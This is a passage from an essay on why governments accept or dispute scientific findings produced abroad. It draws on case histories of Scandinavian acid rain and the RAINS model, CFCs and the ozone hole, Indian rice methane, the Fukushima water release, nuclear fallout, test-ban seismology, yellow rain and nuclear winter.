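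The three academies agreed to study four questions: what determines whether a lake can support fish, which features of the surrounding land keep its water fit for them, how far acid deposition was damaging those features in southern Scandinavia, and what given cuts in sulphur would achieve there. Governments needed the last answer most, because installing scrubbers would waste money if the lakes didn't recover. The questions did not cover forests, but the CEGB agreed to pay for an extension if the academies saw good scientific reason for one.

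As part of the work, the *Royal Society Water Acidification Project (SWAP) Palaeolimnology Programme* studied lake sediments in all three countries to trace when the lakes had turned acid and to test explanations that would have cleared the power stations. It used diatoms, microscopic algae whose glassy shells survive in mud for thousands of years. Each species tolerates a certain range of acidity, so the species in each layer indicate how acid the water was when the layer formed. If a change in farming or forestry had caused the damage, the diatoms should have changed when the land use did. If industrial pollution was responsible, lakes in undisturbed catchments should also have turned acid after industrialisation, and their mud should contain soot from the same period.

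#### What Britain did

Before the programme finished, the British government announced a decision in principle to fit scrubbers to three large power stations. The announcement came on 11 September 1986, the day Thatcher arrived in Norway on an official visit. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported in *The World* that police in Oslo used dogs and tear gas against 1,500 protesters outside a state dinner, and that British industrial emissions were one of the protesters' two grievances.

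The commitment was conditional. Hansard's *Acid Rain Control Measures* records that a minister told the House of Lords soon afterwards that the government would not make a final decision to begin installation until it had studied a report due from the three academies the following spring. When a peer asked twice whether the government now accepted that British emissions were responsible for barren lakes and dying forests in Scandinavia, the minister accepted only that they contributed. In Hansard (1986), another minister estimated that the three-station programme would reduce sulphur deposition in Scandinavia by only 1% to 2% by 1997.

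In terms of the four levels of acceptance, Britain partly conceded the finding and changed its policy a little. It went further in 1988, when it agreed to a European directive that committed it to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 60% from 1980 levels by 2003 (Hansard, 1990). At the dinner that closed SWAP in 1990, Thatcher thanked the scientists of all three countries for showing how soil chemistry and the path of rainwater through the ground determine the acidity of lakes, and promised to meet the commitment in full (*Speech to Royal Society Dinner*).

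The best evidence of why Britain acted is *Acid Rain*, a confidential minute that the environment secretary, Nicholas Ridley, sent to Thatcher in June 1988. It described damage to Norwegian lakes and soils as "a prominent consideration" in the 1986 decision. Ridley had little reason to flatter the Norwegians in a private document, so the minute is reasonably good evidence that a foreign finding influenced policy. An annex cited SWAP as an important part of research into the amount of acid that soils can tolerate. Early indications were that sulphur was falling on sensitive soils in Norway and Britain at about twice the rate those soils could tolerate in the long run.

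Ridley also gave several reasons that had nothing to do with trust in Scandinavian science. Britain was the only European Community member unable to accept the proposed targets, and he expected it to be blamed if the talks failed. The government was about to sell the electricity industry, and he argued that investors would pay less for it if they didn't know what pollution rules to expect. The cost also now looked bearable, since even the toughest version of the deal would add about half a per cent to electricity prices if the companies could pass the cost on to customers. A Treasury official, N. I. Holgate, recommended agreement mainly because it would remove uncertainty before the sale.

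There was also new evidence that acid rain was damaging Wales, Cumbria, the southern Pennines and the Scottish uplands more than scientists had thought. About 80% of the sulphur deposited in Britain came from British sources, so cutting emissions would benefit British anglers as well as Norwegian ones. In terms of the cheap-talk model, this narrowed the gap between the two countries' preferred policies. It could explain Britain's change of position even if British officials trusted Norwegian scientists no more than before.

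Critics thought the call for more research was mostly a way to put off spending. Hajer reports that analysts described the government's appeals to scientific uncertainty as a "fig leaf" for a policy it had already chosen. The timing partly supports them, since a five-year study begun in 1983 gave ministers a reason to wait. But if delay had been the only purpose, the government could have waited until 1990. Marshall wrote to Thatcher about acid rain in July 1986, and the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Environmental Affairs* lists her reply under the heading "new evidence on acid rain". Marshall ran the power stations, so if he argued that the evidence had become stronger, he was speaking against his organisation's financial interest, and his warning should count for more than another from Oslo.

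The programme probably made a real but limited contribution. It published its final results only after the main decisions, so the results can't have influenced those decisions. But it put British scientists whom ministers already knew in charge of testing the foreign claim. Sir John Mason, who directed it, was one of the five experts who had briefed Thatcher in 1984.

#### The RAINS model

By the late 1980s most European governments agreed that sulphur did harm, but they still disagreed about how much each should cut. Many of them had signed a protocol in 1985 requiring each to cut emissions by 30%, although Britain stayed out. They had no shared computer model at the time, as the Dutch account *Use of the RAINS model in acid rain negotiations in Europe* points out, so agreement didn't depend on one.

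Requiring every country to cut sulphur emissions by the same percentage is a crude rule. A tonne of sulphur does far more harm when it falls on Norwegian granite than on limestone, which neutralises acid, and a country that has already fitted scrubbers must pay more to cut its next tonne. To improve on the rule, negotiators needed to know where each country's pollution fell, how much the soil there could absorb, and what it would cost to prevent. Neighbouring countries would have been suspicious of any government that supplied those numbers, because the numbers determined how much they would pay.

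The numbers came from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research centre near Vienna funded by scientific organisations from both sides of the Cold War. Its researchers began building the Regional Acidification Information and Simulation model, or RAINS, in 1983. Hordijk and Amann (2007), in *How Science and Policy Combined to Combat Air Pollution Problems*, explain that the model linked three sets of calculations. The first estimated emissions from each country's energy use and the cost of controlling them, the second traced the pollution through the air, and the third compared the pollution deposited in each area with that area's critical load, the amount of acid an ecosystem can take each year without lasting damage.

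Governments could check part of the RAINS model themselves. A foreign ministry couldn't easily check the atmospheric chemistry, but it could check the figures for its own country's power stations, which it cared about most. IIASA went through the input data with each country in bilateral meetings, and a ministry that disliked the official energy forecasts could enter its own and see how the results changed. Non-specialists could learn to run the model in a few hours. According to IIASA's *The RAINS Model*, the institute had supplied some 900 copies to governments, companies, universities and environmental groups by the late 1990s.

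In 1992 the negotiators asked IIASA to compare several plans. One would reduce the share of ecosystems receiving more sulphur than their critical load from 30% in 1990 to 7%. With minor changes, this plan became the basis of the Oslo Protocol, which 33 governments signed in 1994. Each country received its own target, which Hordijk and Amann estimated was several billion euros a year cheaper than an equal cut for every country.

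Two leaders of the work on the model used in the sulphur negotiations credit its acceptance to its multinational team and joint funding, and suggest that governments would have distrusted a purely Russian or Swedish model. This is plausible, but they are judging their own work, and no rival national model with the same content exists for comparison. Governments may also have signed because the targets suited them. Emissions were already falling as power companies switched to gas and heavy industry collapsed in eastern Europe, and some scholars argue that the sulphur protocols mostly recorded what countries would have done anyway. The model's more distinctive achievement was that governments accepted unequal cuts based on someone else's calculation, which is harder to explain by self-interest alone, at least for countries given tougher targets.

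### The ozone layer

In 1974 Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in aerosol sprays and refrigerators, would rise into the stratosphere, break apart in strong sunlight and release chlorine that destroys ozone. Ozone shields life on the ground from ultraviolet radiation, so its loss would cause more skin cancer. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978. Britain and France, which had large CFC producers, were much more sceptical, and British officials pointed out that nobody had yet observed any ozone loss.

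Several national and international assessments examined ozone loss before 1987, according to the National Academies, so for a decade governments could choose among reports. The forecasts depended on laboratory measurements of dozens of chemical reactions and changed each time those measurements were corrected. Successive reports by the US National Academy of Sciences put the eventual loss of ozone at about 7% in 1976, more than 16% in 1979, 5% to 9% in 1982 and 2% to 4% in 1984. A European official who wanted to wait could cite the latest American figure as a reason.

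In the mid-1980s the World Meteorological Organization and NASA led a single assessment in place of the competing ones. Robert Watson, an atmospheric chemist at NASA, organised the work, and about 150 scientists from 11 countries took part. The sponsors included the European Commission and the West German research ministry. The three-volume report, published in early 1986, found that the amounts of the two main CFCs in the air had roughly doubled in ten years, and that emissions at the 1980 rate would eventually reduce ozone by about 9%.

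An American agency ran the assessment while the American government was pressing for controls, so it was linked to an interested party. But European scientists, some of whom advised the sceptical governments, had worked through the same data and signed the same conclusions, which made it hard for their ministers to rely on a separate national interpretation of the science. The assessment also reported how forecasts varied with assumptions about future emissions. Almost every model predicted serious ozone losses if CFC use kept growing, despite the remaining disagreement about the chemistry. In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), the political scientist Edward Parson gives the assessment much of the credit for narrowing the dispute.

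The European Community first proposed to cap CFC production at around existing levels, but later accepted stricter limits. In September 1987 it and 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Oppenheimer, Oreskes and colleagues (2019) write in *Discerning Experts*, a study of how scientists conduct assessments, that the ozone assessments contributed directly to the protocol. They contrast these with the American government's acid rain assessment, whose first phase took ten years and cost nearly $600 million, and which some people blame for delaying action.

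Industrial interests changed at about the same time. American producers had already lost most of their aerosol market and faced possible further rules at home, which would put them at a disadvantage unless European rivals had to follow them too. In 1986 DuPont, the largest producer, endorsed international limits. Members of Congress were threatening trade restrictions against countries that refused such limits. In a 1994 article in *International Organization*, Detlef Sprinz and Tapani Vaahtoranta tried to explain countries' positions on acid rain and ozone using only how vulnerable each country was to the damage and how much it would have to pay to prevent it. These two factors predicted many of the positions fairly well without reference to who had produced the science.

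#### The ozone hole

The best-known ozone finding came from researchers from one country, without a joint assessment. In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that springtime ozone above their station at Halley Bay had fallen by more than a third since the 1970s. No model had predicted the decline. They had measured it from the ground, mainly at one site, with a type of instrument designed in the 1920s.

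Scientists in other countries believed the reports of ozone loss over Antarctica within months because NASA could check them against data from its Nimbus 7 satellite, which had been measuring ozone there since 1978. The processing software had marked very low readings as possible errors, and when NASA's scientists rechecked the data, they found the same loss over an area the size of the continent. The two sets of measurements came from different teams and instruments, so they were unlikely to share a mistake.

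The British team's finding was also awkward for its own country, which was resisting tighter controls on CFCs at the time. Foreign governments had no reason to think that a British public body had exaggerated a danger to hurt British industry. They could also agree that the hole existed without giving anything up.

Agreement on the cause of the Antarctic ozone hole, which did have a cost, came more slowly than agreement that the hole existed. Some scientists blamed chlorine from CFCs, others a change in air currents or the solar cycle. The Montreal negotiators deliberately did not consider the hole because its cause was unsettled. The decisive evidence came from NASA flights through the hole in August and September 1987, which found that chlorine monoxide, a by-product of ozone destruction, rose steeply where ozone fell. Most of the analysis appeared after governments had signed the protocol,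 and it helped to persuade them in 1990 to phase out CFCs altogether. So countries can quickly accept a finding from a single country when they can check it, but the finding they accepted quickly in this case was only that the hole existed, and it left open who was responsible.

### Methane and India's rice fields

In 1990 the World Resources Institute, a research organisation in Washington, published a ranking of countries by their contribution to global warming. The United States came first, followed by the Soviet Union, Brazil, China and India. The ranking gave developing countries a large share of the blame, chiefly because it counted carbon dioxide from cleared forests and methane from cattle and flooded rice fields. Methane traps much more heat than the same weight of carbon dioxide.

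In *Global Warming in an Unequal World* (1991), Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain of the Centre for Science and Environment in New Delhi called the ranking an example of environmental colonialism. They doubted some of the data but objected mainly to the accounting. Oceans, forests and chemical reactions in the air remove a large part of the greenhouse gases people emit. The institute had in effect credited each country with a share of this removal in proportion to its emissions, so the biggest polluters received the biggest credit. Agarwal and Narain argued that the planet's capacity to absorb these gases belongs equally to everyone and that countries should share it by population.

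The same measurements can give very different results depending on how countries are credited for the gas that nature removes. Suppose a rich country of 100 million people emits 90 units of gas, a poor country of 900 million emits 60, and nature removes 60 of the 150. If credit is proportional to emissions, the poor country is responsible for 36 of the 90 units that remain, or 40%. If credit is proportional to population, the poor country receives nine-tenths of it and is responsible for only 6 units, or about 7%.

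The two sides disagreed about fairness, so better instruments could not have settled the dispute. The institute's researchers had built a moral judgment into a table that looked like a measurement. Agarwal and Narain also refused to treat methane from a subsistence farmer's paddy field as equivalent to carbon dioxide from a rich country's cars, because the farmer needs the crop for food.

The US Environmental Protection Agency had estimated that Indian rice fields released about 38 million tonnes of methane a year, extrapolating from a few studies of European and American fields. In 1991 the Indian physicist A. P. Mitra and his colleagues organised a national campaign to measure the emissions. In several regions and on different types of field, teams placed airtight boxes over growing rice and sampled the air at intervals to record how fast methane built up. They estimated total emissions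 at about 4 million tonnes a year, with a range of roughly 3 to 5 million. Emissions were lower because many Indian fields depend on rain and dry out during the season, which stops the microbes that produce methane, and many have little organic matter for the microbes to feed on.

India's government had an interest in a low figure, so its preference for the new one is weak evidence that the figure was right. Stronger evidence comes from the IPCC, which lowered its estimate of methane emissions from the world's rice fields from 110 million tonnes a year in its 1990 report to 60 million in its 1992 supplement, citing new field studies in Asia. Later inventories of Indian emissions have stayed close to Mitra's result. The Indian sceptics were right about the number, and a government that had accepted the American estimate out of respect for the agency's reputation would have been wrong by a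 factor of nine. Discovering such an error takes domestic scientists, and many poorer countries had none who could do the fieldwork.

Around 2000, the political scientist Frank Biermann interviewed Indian experts and officials about global environmental assessments. He begins *Institutions for scientific advice* (2002) from the premise that governments need scientific information about both the problem and the options for coping with it. He found that global assessments had only limited influence in India, and that many interviewees thought they reflected the priorities of rich countries. He argued that developing countries needed secure places in the process, which the IPCC had begun to provide by paying for their scientists to attend and giving them a share of its leading posts.

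His interviews are good evidence of how Indian experts judged legitimacy, but they can't show that India would have acted differently if it had thought the assessments fairer. Indian scientists became more involved in the IPCC, and Rajendra Pachauri chaired it from 2002 to 2015. Indian governments generally accepted the IPCC's account of the climate but continued to insist that rich countries act first, as Agarwal and Narain had. India also stayed out of the Global Methane Pledge, partly out of concern for small farmers, though more than 100 countries joined it in 2021. Participation apparently helped India accept the science but didn't change its view of its own obligations.

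### The Fukushima water

After the accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011, its operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had to keep cooling the melted fuel with water, which became radioactive. TEPCO filtered the water and stored it in more than 1,000 tanks, which held over 1.3 million cubic metres by 2023. The filters remove most radioactive substances but not tritium, a form of hydrogen that becomes part of the water itself. In 2021 the Japanese government, relying on Japanese studies that found the risk negligible, announced that TEPCO would dilute the water and release it into the Pacific over several decades.

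China, South Korea and several Pacific island states objected to Japan's plan to release treated water from the Fukushima nuclear plant. They depended on data from the plant's operator, TEPCO, which had a record of concealing safety problems, and from the Japanese government, which wanted the storage tanks removed. The Pacific Islands Forum, which represents governments in the region, appointed its own panel of scientists, most of whom thought the data were inadequate.

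Japan asked the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to review its plan to release treated water from the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant into the sea. The agency assembled a task force with experts from 11 countries, including China, South Korea and Russia, and laboratories outside Japan analysed water samples to check the measurements made by TEPCO, the plant's operator. In July 2023 the IAEA concluded that the plan met international safety standards and that the effect on people and the environment would be negligible. Few single-country findings have had such thorough outside review. The IAEA had recognised expertise and a multinational staff, and China contributed more to its regular budget than Japan did.

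China rejected the conclusion anyway. The Chinese member of the task force told *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, that the agency had published in haste and made only limited use of the experts' comments. When the release began on 24 August 2023, China banned all Japanese seafood, including scallops from Hokkaido, hundreds of kilometres from the plant. China had been the largest buyer of Japan's seafood exports, taking more than a fifth of them.

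Some of China's objections had substance. The IAEA assessed whether the plan was safe, but not whether Japan should have chosen it over longer storage or evaporation. Japan had already made that choice when it asked for the review, and the IAEA stated that its review was neither a recommendation nor an endorsement. A country that received part of the water and none of the benefit could fairly complain that the review did not compare the plan with the alternatives. The IAEA also has a mandate to promote the peaceful use of nuclear energy, which critics saw as giving it a stake in the outcome.

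These objections don't account for the scale of China's ban. Chinese nuclear plants release tritium into the sea during normal operation, and some release more than the yearly limit for Fukushima, although Chinese officials replied that their water had never touched melted fuel. South Korea borders the same sea and received the same review, but it reacted differently. The most obvious difference between the two governments was what they wanted from Japan. South Korea's government was trying to repair relations, and it announced that the plan met international standards even though polls found that most South Koreans opposed it. It also kept its existing ban on seafood from Fukushima and seven nearby prefectures.

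In September 2024 Japan and China announced an agreement under which the IAEA would expand its monitoring to let China and other countries take their own samples at important points in the release, and China would gradually resume imports. Chinese scientists had already joined an IAEA mission that collected seawater and fish in October 2023, but the agreement allowed them to test water from the plant in their own laboratories. Scientists from China, South Korea and Switzerland took samples over the following months. In June 2025 China's customs authority reported that the results showed nothing abnormal and lifted the ban for 37 of Japan's 47 prefectures. The first shipment, six tonnes of Hokkaido scallops, left in early November.

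China had refused to rely on foreign measurements and changed its policy after it was allowed to help make them, which looks like strong evidence that participation matters. But relations between the two governments had also improved during 2024, and the sampling could have given Beijing a respectable reason for a step it already wanted to take. On the evidence up to that point, nobody outside the Chinese government could say whether participation or better relations mattered more.

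Events over the next two weeks made the political explanation much more likely. On 7 November Japan's new prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could create a situation in which Japan might use force. On 19 November Japanese media reported that China had told Japan it was halting seafood imports again, saying the treated water needed further monitoring. China's foreign ministry said that Japan had not supplied technical documents it had promised, and that after Takaichi's remarks there would be no market for Japanese seafood in any case. The IAEA had reported no new hazard, and Chinese scientists still had the access China had negotiated the year before.

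This sequence is rare and useful because the research process and its results stayed the same while political relations changed. It also does not fit easily with the idea that governments resist findings mainly when acting on them is expensive. Accepting the IAEA's conclusion would have cost China almost nothing. Rejecting it gave China a way to press Japan, and a safety objection is easier to defend under trade rules than open retaliation. When a government gains more by disputing a finding than by accepting it, a neutral body can't remove that motive by measuring better or by including the government's scientists. The IAEA could still help third countries decide whom to believe, and it gave China a way to reopen its market without admitting that the ban had been a mistake.

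## Case histories of weapons disputes

Japan could let Chinese scientists sample the Fukushima water without revealing military secrets, but in a weapons dispute, the government that published a finding may withhold evidence to protect its bomb designs or its spies. The government that doubts the finding is also often an enemy. Governments faced one or both of these problems in disputes over fallout from nuclear tests, the detection of those tests, an alleged poison called yellow rain, and the effect of nuclear war on the climate.

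### Fallout and the UN radiation committee

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. It was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers had predicted, and radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. All 23 crew members fell ill, and the radio operator died that September.

Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), falsely told reporters that the Japanese fishing boat must have been well inside the danger zone. He also suggested that chemicals in the coral dust had burned the crew's skin. The AEC both built the bombs and judged how dangerous it was to test them. It refused to tell Japanese doctors exactly what the ash contained because that would reveal how the bomb worked. Japanese chemists analysed the ash themselves within weeks. From their results, the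 physicist Joseph Rotblat, in London, worked out that much of the bomb's energy came from splitting ordinary uranium, which made it far dirtier than the public had been led to think. Strauss had also said that ocean currents would make the fallout harmless within a few miles, but that summer a Japanese research ship found radioactive seawater hundreds of miles from Bikini.

In February 1955 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) reported that all the tests so far had given the average American about as much radiation as one chest X-ray. The report did little to calm people. Geneticists had pointed out that a dose too small to hurt any one person would still cause some harmful mutations if everybody received it. People also had less trust in the AEC's assurance that it had counted everything after the *Lucky Dragon* incident.

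The Federation of American Scientists proposed that a United Nations commission assess the hazard from nuclear tests. The United States government came to support a UN committee partly because other governments were calling for an end to testing, and it found a scientific study more acceptable than a ban. On 3 December 1955 the General Assembly voted unanimously to create the United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR).

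UNSCEAR's members weren't neutral, because each was a scientist chosen by one of fifteen governments. Three of those governments were testing bombs (the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain), and two others, India and Japan, wanted the tests to stop. The members assembled data that governments sent in. According to a record of the 1955 debate in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, a delegate objected that the draft resolution would keep the scientists from considering information from outside the UN's membership. Japan, which had the most reason to measure fallout, was not yet a UN member. The final text also allowed data from members of the UN's specialised agencies.

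In the first report, published in August 1958, scientists from both blocs agreed that fallout had reached the whole world, that it was heaviest in the northern temperate belt, and that it had so far added only a little to the radiation people receive from rocks and cosmic rays. They also agreed that even the smallest doses were likely to cause some genetic harm. They didn't know whether small doses cause cancer, so their estimates of leukaemia cases from the tests ran from zero, if radiation is harmless below some threshold, to many thousands, if it isn't. The findings roughly matched what the AEC had said about the average dose, but supported its critics' view that a small dose could still do harm.

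The Soviet member of the UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) wanted it to call for an immediate end to nuclear testing, but most members thought this was outside their task. When the UN General Assembly's First Committee discussed UNSCEAR in 1958, a delegate cited an article by the American biologist Barry Commoner. Commoner argued that scientists could estimate the harm from fallout but had no special authority to weigh it against the military value of the tests.

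UNSCEAR claims that its first two reports provided the scientific basis for the 1963 treaty in which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain gave up nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. The reports probably helped, since the negotiators didn't have to argue about whether fallout was real. But the treaty allowed underground tests, so the three governments could stop spreading fallout and still develop weapons. Governments still accept the committee's authority. The IAEA's *UNSCEAR* describes it as the world's authoritative voice on radiation, and VietnamPlus' *Vietnam reaffirms ASEAN support for UN radiation scientific committee* reports that south-east Asian governments praise its independence and worry about its finances.

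### Detecting nuclear tests

Governments would not agree to ban all nuclear tests unless they could detect violations. In the summer of 1958, scientists from four Western and four communist countries met in Geneva for seven weeks at the Conference of Experts to work out whether this was possible. They agreed on a network of about 170 posts on land and 10 on ships. The posts would record pressure waves in the air, collect radioactive dust, pick up the radio pulse from a bomb, and measure tremors in the ground.

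A bomb exploded deep underground can be detected mainly by its tremors. The explosion pushes rock outwards on all sides, so every seismometer should first record a push. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, so some seismometers first record a push and others a pull. Background noise can easily hide that first movement if the event is small. The experts thought their network could identify most events on land equivalent to 5 kilotons (5,000 tons of TNT) or more. That would leave 20 to 100 unexplained tremors a year, and inspectors would have to visit the sites of some of them.

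This agreement was based on records of a single US underground nuclear explosion in Nevada in 1957. In October 1958 the United States set off several more, with better instruments around them. The signals were weaker than the experts had expected, so a bomb of a given size looked like a smaller earthquake, and smaller earthquakes are much more common. In January 1959 the United States told the Soviet delegation that the network would work reliably only for explosions of about 20 kilotons or more.

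Soviet negotiators refused to reopen the question. They said the experts had settled it and Washington was looking for a way out. They had grounds for suspicion, because the new data came entirely from American tests, and the AEC, which ran those tests, wanted to continue them. The Soviet Union had not yet exploded a bomb underground, so its scientists had no records of their own to compare. But Moscow also had an interest in keeping the old figures, because more unexplained tremors meant more foreign inspectors on Soviet soil, and Soviet leaders regarded inspectors as spies.

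Soviet scientists eventually agreed to examine the data in November 1959, but the two sides argued for three weeks and wrote separate, hostile conclusions. By then the Americans had added a theory that a country could muffle a bomb by exploding it in a large cavity. This must have sounded like a pretext, but a 1966 test in a Mississippi salt dome confirmed that a cavity muffles an explosion substantially. The American measurements from Nevada were also broadly sound, so the Soviet government had reached the wrong conclusion, though its reasoning about the source was sensible.

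In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva accepted a Swedish proposal for a permanent Group of Scientific Experts. Seismologists from both blocs and neutral countries designed a worldwide exchange of earthquake records, and in 1984 they tested it with real data from dozens of countries. They were not allowed to judge whether such a network would be good enough to monitor a nuclear test ban. That restriction excluded the question governments most wanted answered, but it also removed the main reason for either side to walk out, and the group kept meeting through some of the worst years of the Cold War.

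#### How big was the bomb?

By the 1980s the quarrel was mostly about size. A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, and the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of probably exceeding the limit. Seismologists estimate a bomb's yield, *Y*, in kilotons from its magnitude, *m*, on a scale much like the one for earthquakes. The seismologist John Murphy fitted different formulas for the two countries' main test sites:

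Nevada: *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y*

Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan: *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y*

A 150-kiloton explosion at Semipalatinsk, the largest the treaty allowed, would have a magnitude of about 6.08. Someone who put that magnitude into the formula for Nevada would get about 465 kilotons and conclude that the Soviets had exceeded the limit threefold. The Nevada formula doesn't fit Semipalatinsk because the hot rock under Nevada absorbs more of the seismic waves than the old, cold rock under Kazakhstan. American officials already allowed for some of this difference, but they disagreed with many university seismologists about how much to allow.

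In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to put seismic instruments near the Soviet test site, without either side's military in charge. American university seismologists had the first of three stations in Kazakhstan running by July, and the agreement provided for stations near the Nevada site in return. The Soviets made them switch off their instruments during weapons tests, which resumed in 1987, so the stations couldn't detect a violation. They could still record earthquakes and chemical explosions, which showed how well the local rock carried seismic waves. The results supported the seismologists who thought Washington was overestimating Soviet yields. The CIA had already cut its own estimates in 1986, so the project was not the only thing that changed minds.

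The two governments then measured each other's bombs directly, in the Joint Verification Experiment. Soviet scientists attended an explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and American scientists attended one at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. The Americans lowered an electrical cable into a hole drilled a few metres from the one that held the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable from the bottom up, and instruments at the surface tracked how fast it shortened. A bigger bomb drives a faster shock wave, so the speed gave the yield without anyone looking inside the weapon. Each side also recorded both explosions at its own distant seismic stations, and could then check its formula against a yield it had measured itself.

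In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on new verification rules and ratified the 1974 treaty. Work by the Group of Scientific Experts later became the basis of the global monitoring network for the 1996 treaty that bans all nuclear tests. Even with this network, the 1996 treaty isn't in force. ETV Bharat's *UN Spotlights Nuclear Weapon States' Refusal To Ratify Test Ban Treaty* (2026) reports that nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it still hadn't done so in August 2026, and that Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. In late 2025 Donald Trump accused Russia and China of testing in secret, which both deny. Distant instruments can miss a very small explosion, so the dispute again rests on claims that outsiders can't check.

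### Yellow rain

In September 1981 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, announced that the United States had physical evidence of poison attacks in south-east Asia. Refugees from Laos, many of them Hmong, a minority that had fought on the American side in the Vietnam War, had described aircraft releasing a yellow substance, after which people bled, vomited and died. Haig's evidence was a leaf and stem from Cambodia. A University of Minnesota laboratory had found that they carried unusual amounts of trichothecenes, toxins that certain moulds produce. The State Department later blamed the Soviet Union and its allies for more than 10,000 deaths in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan.

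Other laboratories could not confirm the chemical findings. The US Army's laboratory found no trichothecenes in dozens of samples, and Britain's chemical defence laboratory at Porton Down found none in its samples. Canadian researchers found that moulds in the region could produce the toxins naturally. This left a few positive results, mostly from one university laboratory, on samples that several people had handled before the laboratory received them.

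Scientists examined the yellow spots under a microscope and found that they were mainly pollen. American officials suggested that the Soviets had added it on purpose, to help people inhale the poison. In 1983 the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and the bee specialist Thomas Seeley proposed that the spots were droppings from Asian honeybees, which leave their nests in swarms and defecate in flight. The pollen grains in the samples had lost their contents, as grains do when a bee digests them. Neighboring spots contained pollen from different plants, which made sense if they came from different bees but was hard to explain if they came from one tank. Meselson and Seeley went to Thailand in 1984 and were caught in a shower of bee droppings. Chinese scientists had investigated a similar yellow rain in Jiangsu province in the 1970s and also attributed it to bees.

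The bee explanation accounts for the spots, but it doesn't show that the refugees invented the attacks. The Laotian army did bomb Hmong villages and may have used some other chemical, such as tear gas. The governments of Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan kept out a UN team of investigators. The team interviewed refugees in Thailand and Pakistan and reported in 1982 that it could neither prove nor dismiss the allegations. An American government team that worked in Thailand from 1983 to 1985 couldn't confirm them either. The United States has never withdrawn the accusation, and a few scholars still defend it. Rebecca Katz and Burton Singer argued in 2007 that the testimony, medical records and intelligence, taken together, pointed to real attacks.

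Moscow would have denied the charge whether or not it was true, so its denial was very weak evidence. The Soviet counter-theory was no better. It blamed mould growing on elephant grass that had supposedly spread after American planes sprayed Vietnam's forests with herbicide. Porton Down's results are much more informative, because its scientists couldn't find the poison even though Britain was America's closest ally and stood to gain from proof of a Soviet crime. The British government didn't disclose the results until 1986.

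### Nuclear winter

In 1982 Paul Crutzen, a Dutch chemist working in West Germany, and the American John Birks calculated that smoke from a nuclear war could block much of the sunlight over the northern hemisphere. Five American scientists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, followed this up in *Science* in December 1983 with a paper known by their initials, TTAPS. According to *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (2024), a review by Johns Hopkins APL, a laboratory that does much of its work for the American military, TTAPS concluded that smoke carried into the stratosphere could chill large parts of the Earth for months. In its main scenario, temperatures far from the coast fell to between −15°C and −25°C.

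TTAPS treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, without winds, seasons or oceans. In Moscow, Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov ran a three-dimensional model that included all three in a coarse form, and they too found severe cooling. Their result was only partly independent of the Western work, although Soviet officials presented it as independent confirmation. Aleksandrov and Stenchikov had adapted an older American climate model and taken their war scenarios and smoke estimates from the Western papers. If Crutzen, Birks and TTAPS had overestimated the smoke, the Soviet results would be wrong for the same reason. The two teams had separately tested only how the air responds to a given amount of smoke.

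The CIA's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* examined what Soviet leaders thought of the hypothesis and how far they were using it as propaganda, but did not assess the science. The copy published by The Black Vault, a website that collects declassified documents, is dated December 1984 and shows that the sources included a Soviet scientist who had defected. It was reasonable to ask about propaganda, but the answer does not affect whether smoke blocks sunlight. Sagan, who opposed the arms race, also had a cause to promote, and he announced the findings in a Sunday magazine two months before *Science* published them.

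An international review called ENUWAR, for "environmental consequences of nuclear war", had a better claim to independence. It was organised by the Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment, part of the worldwide federation of scientific academies. About 300 scientists from more than 30 countries took part, including Americans and Soviets, and it reported in 1985. The review shifted attention from freezing to hunger. Even moderate cooling in the growing season could ruin harvests, and more people might starve than die in the explosions, many of them in countries that no bomb had hit. This made the subject relevant to governments like India's, which had no say in whether the superpowers fought. Diaz-Maurin (2024) recalls in *UN to conduct new study of the broad impacts of nuclear war* that a UN study published in 1988 confirmed that the climatic effects threatened distant countries.

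Nuclear winter research had little effect on policy. The Pentagon told Congress in 1985 that a nuclear war could have severe climatic effects but that this gave no reason to change American strategy. Mikhail Gorbachev said many years later that Soviet and American models of nuclear winter had spurred him to act on disarmament. He may have meant it, but politicians often credit their decisions to higher motives than saving money, and the Soviet Union could no longer afford the arms race.

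#### The American study of 2025

Research picked up again in 2007, when a group that included Stenchikov, by then in the United States, estimated that even a war between India and Pakistan would cool the whole planet. In 2018 modellers at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, simulated the fires in more detail and found that much less soot would reach the stratosphere. Congress asked the US National Academies to review the subject. Their report, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*, came out in June 2025 and found large uncertainties at every step from the explosion to the harvest. These uncertainties compound, and the report concluded that nobody can currently give precise figures for the consequences of a given war.

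The amount of soot that reaches the stratosphere from a burning city depends on how much fuel the city contains, what share of it burns, what share of that turns to soot, and what share of the soot rises high enough. Because these factors are multiplied together, the estimated total could be as much as 16 times too low or too high if each true value were half or double the best estimate. The four errors would rarely all be in the same direction, but a much smaller error could still make the difference between predicting a bad harvest and predicting a global famine.

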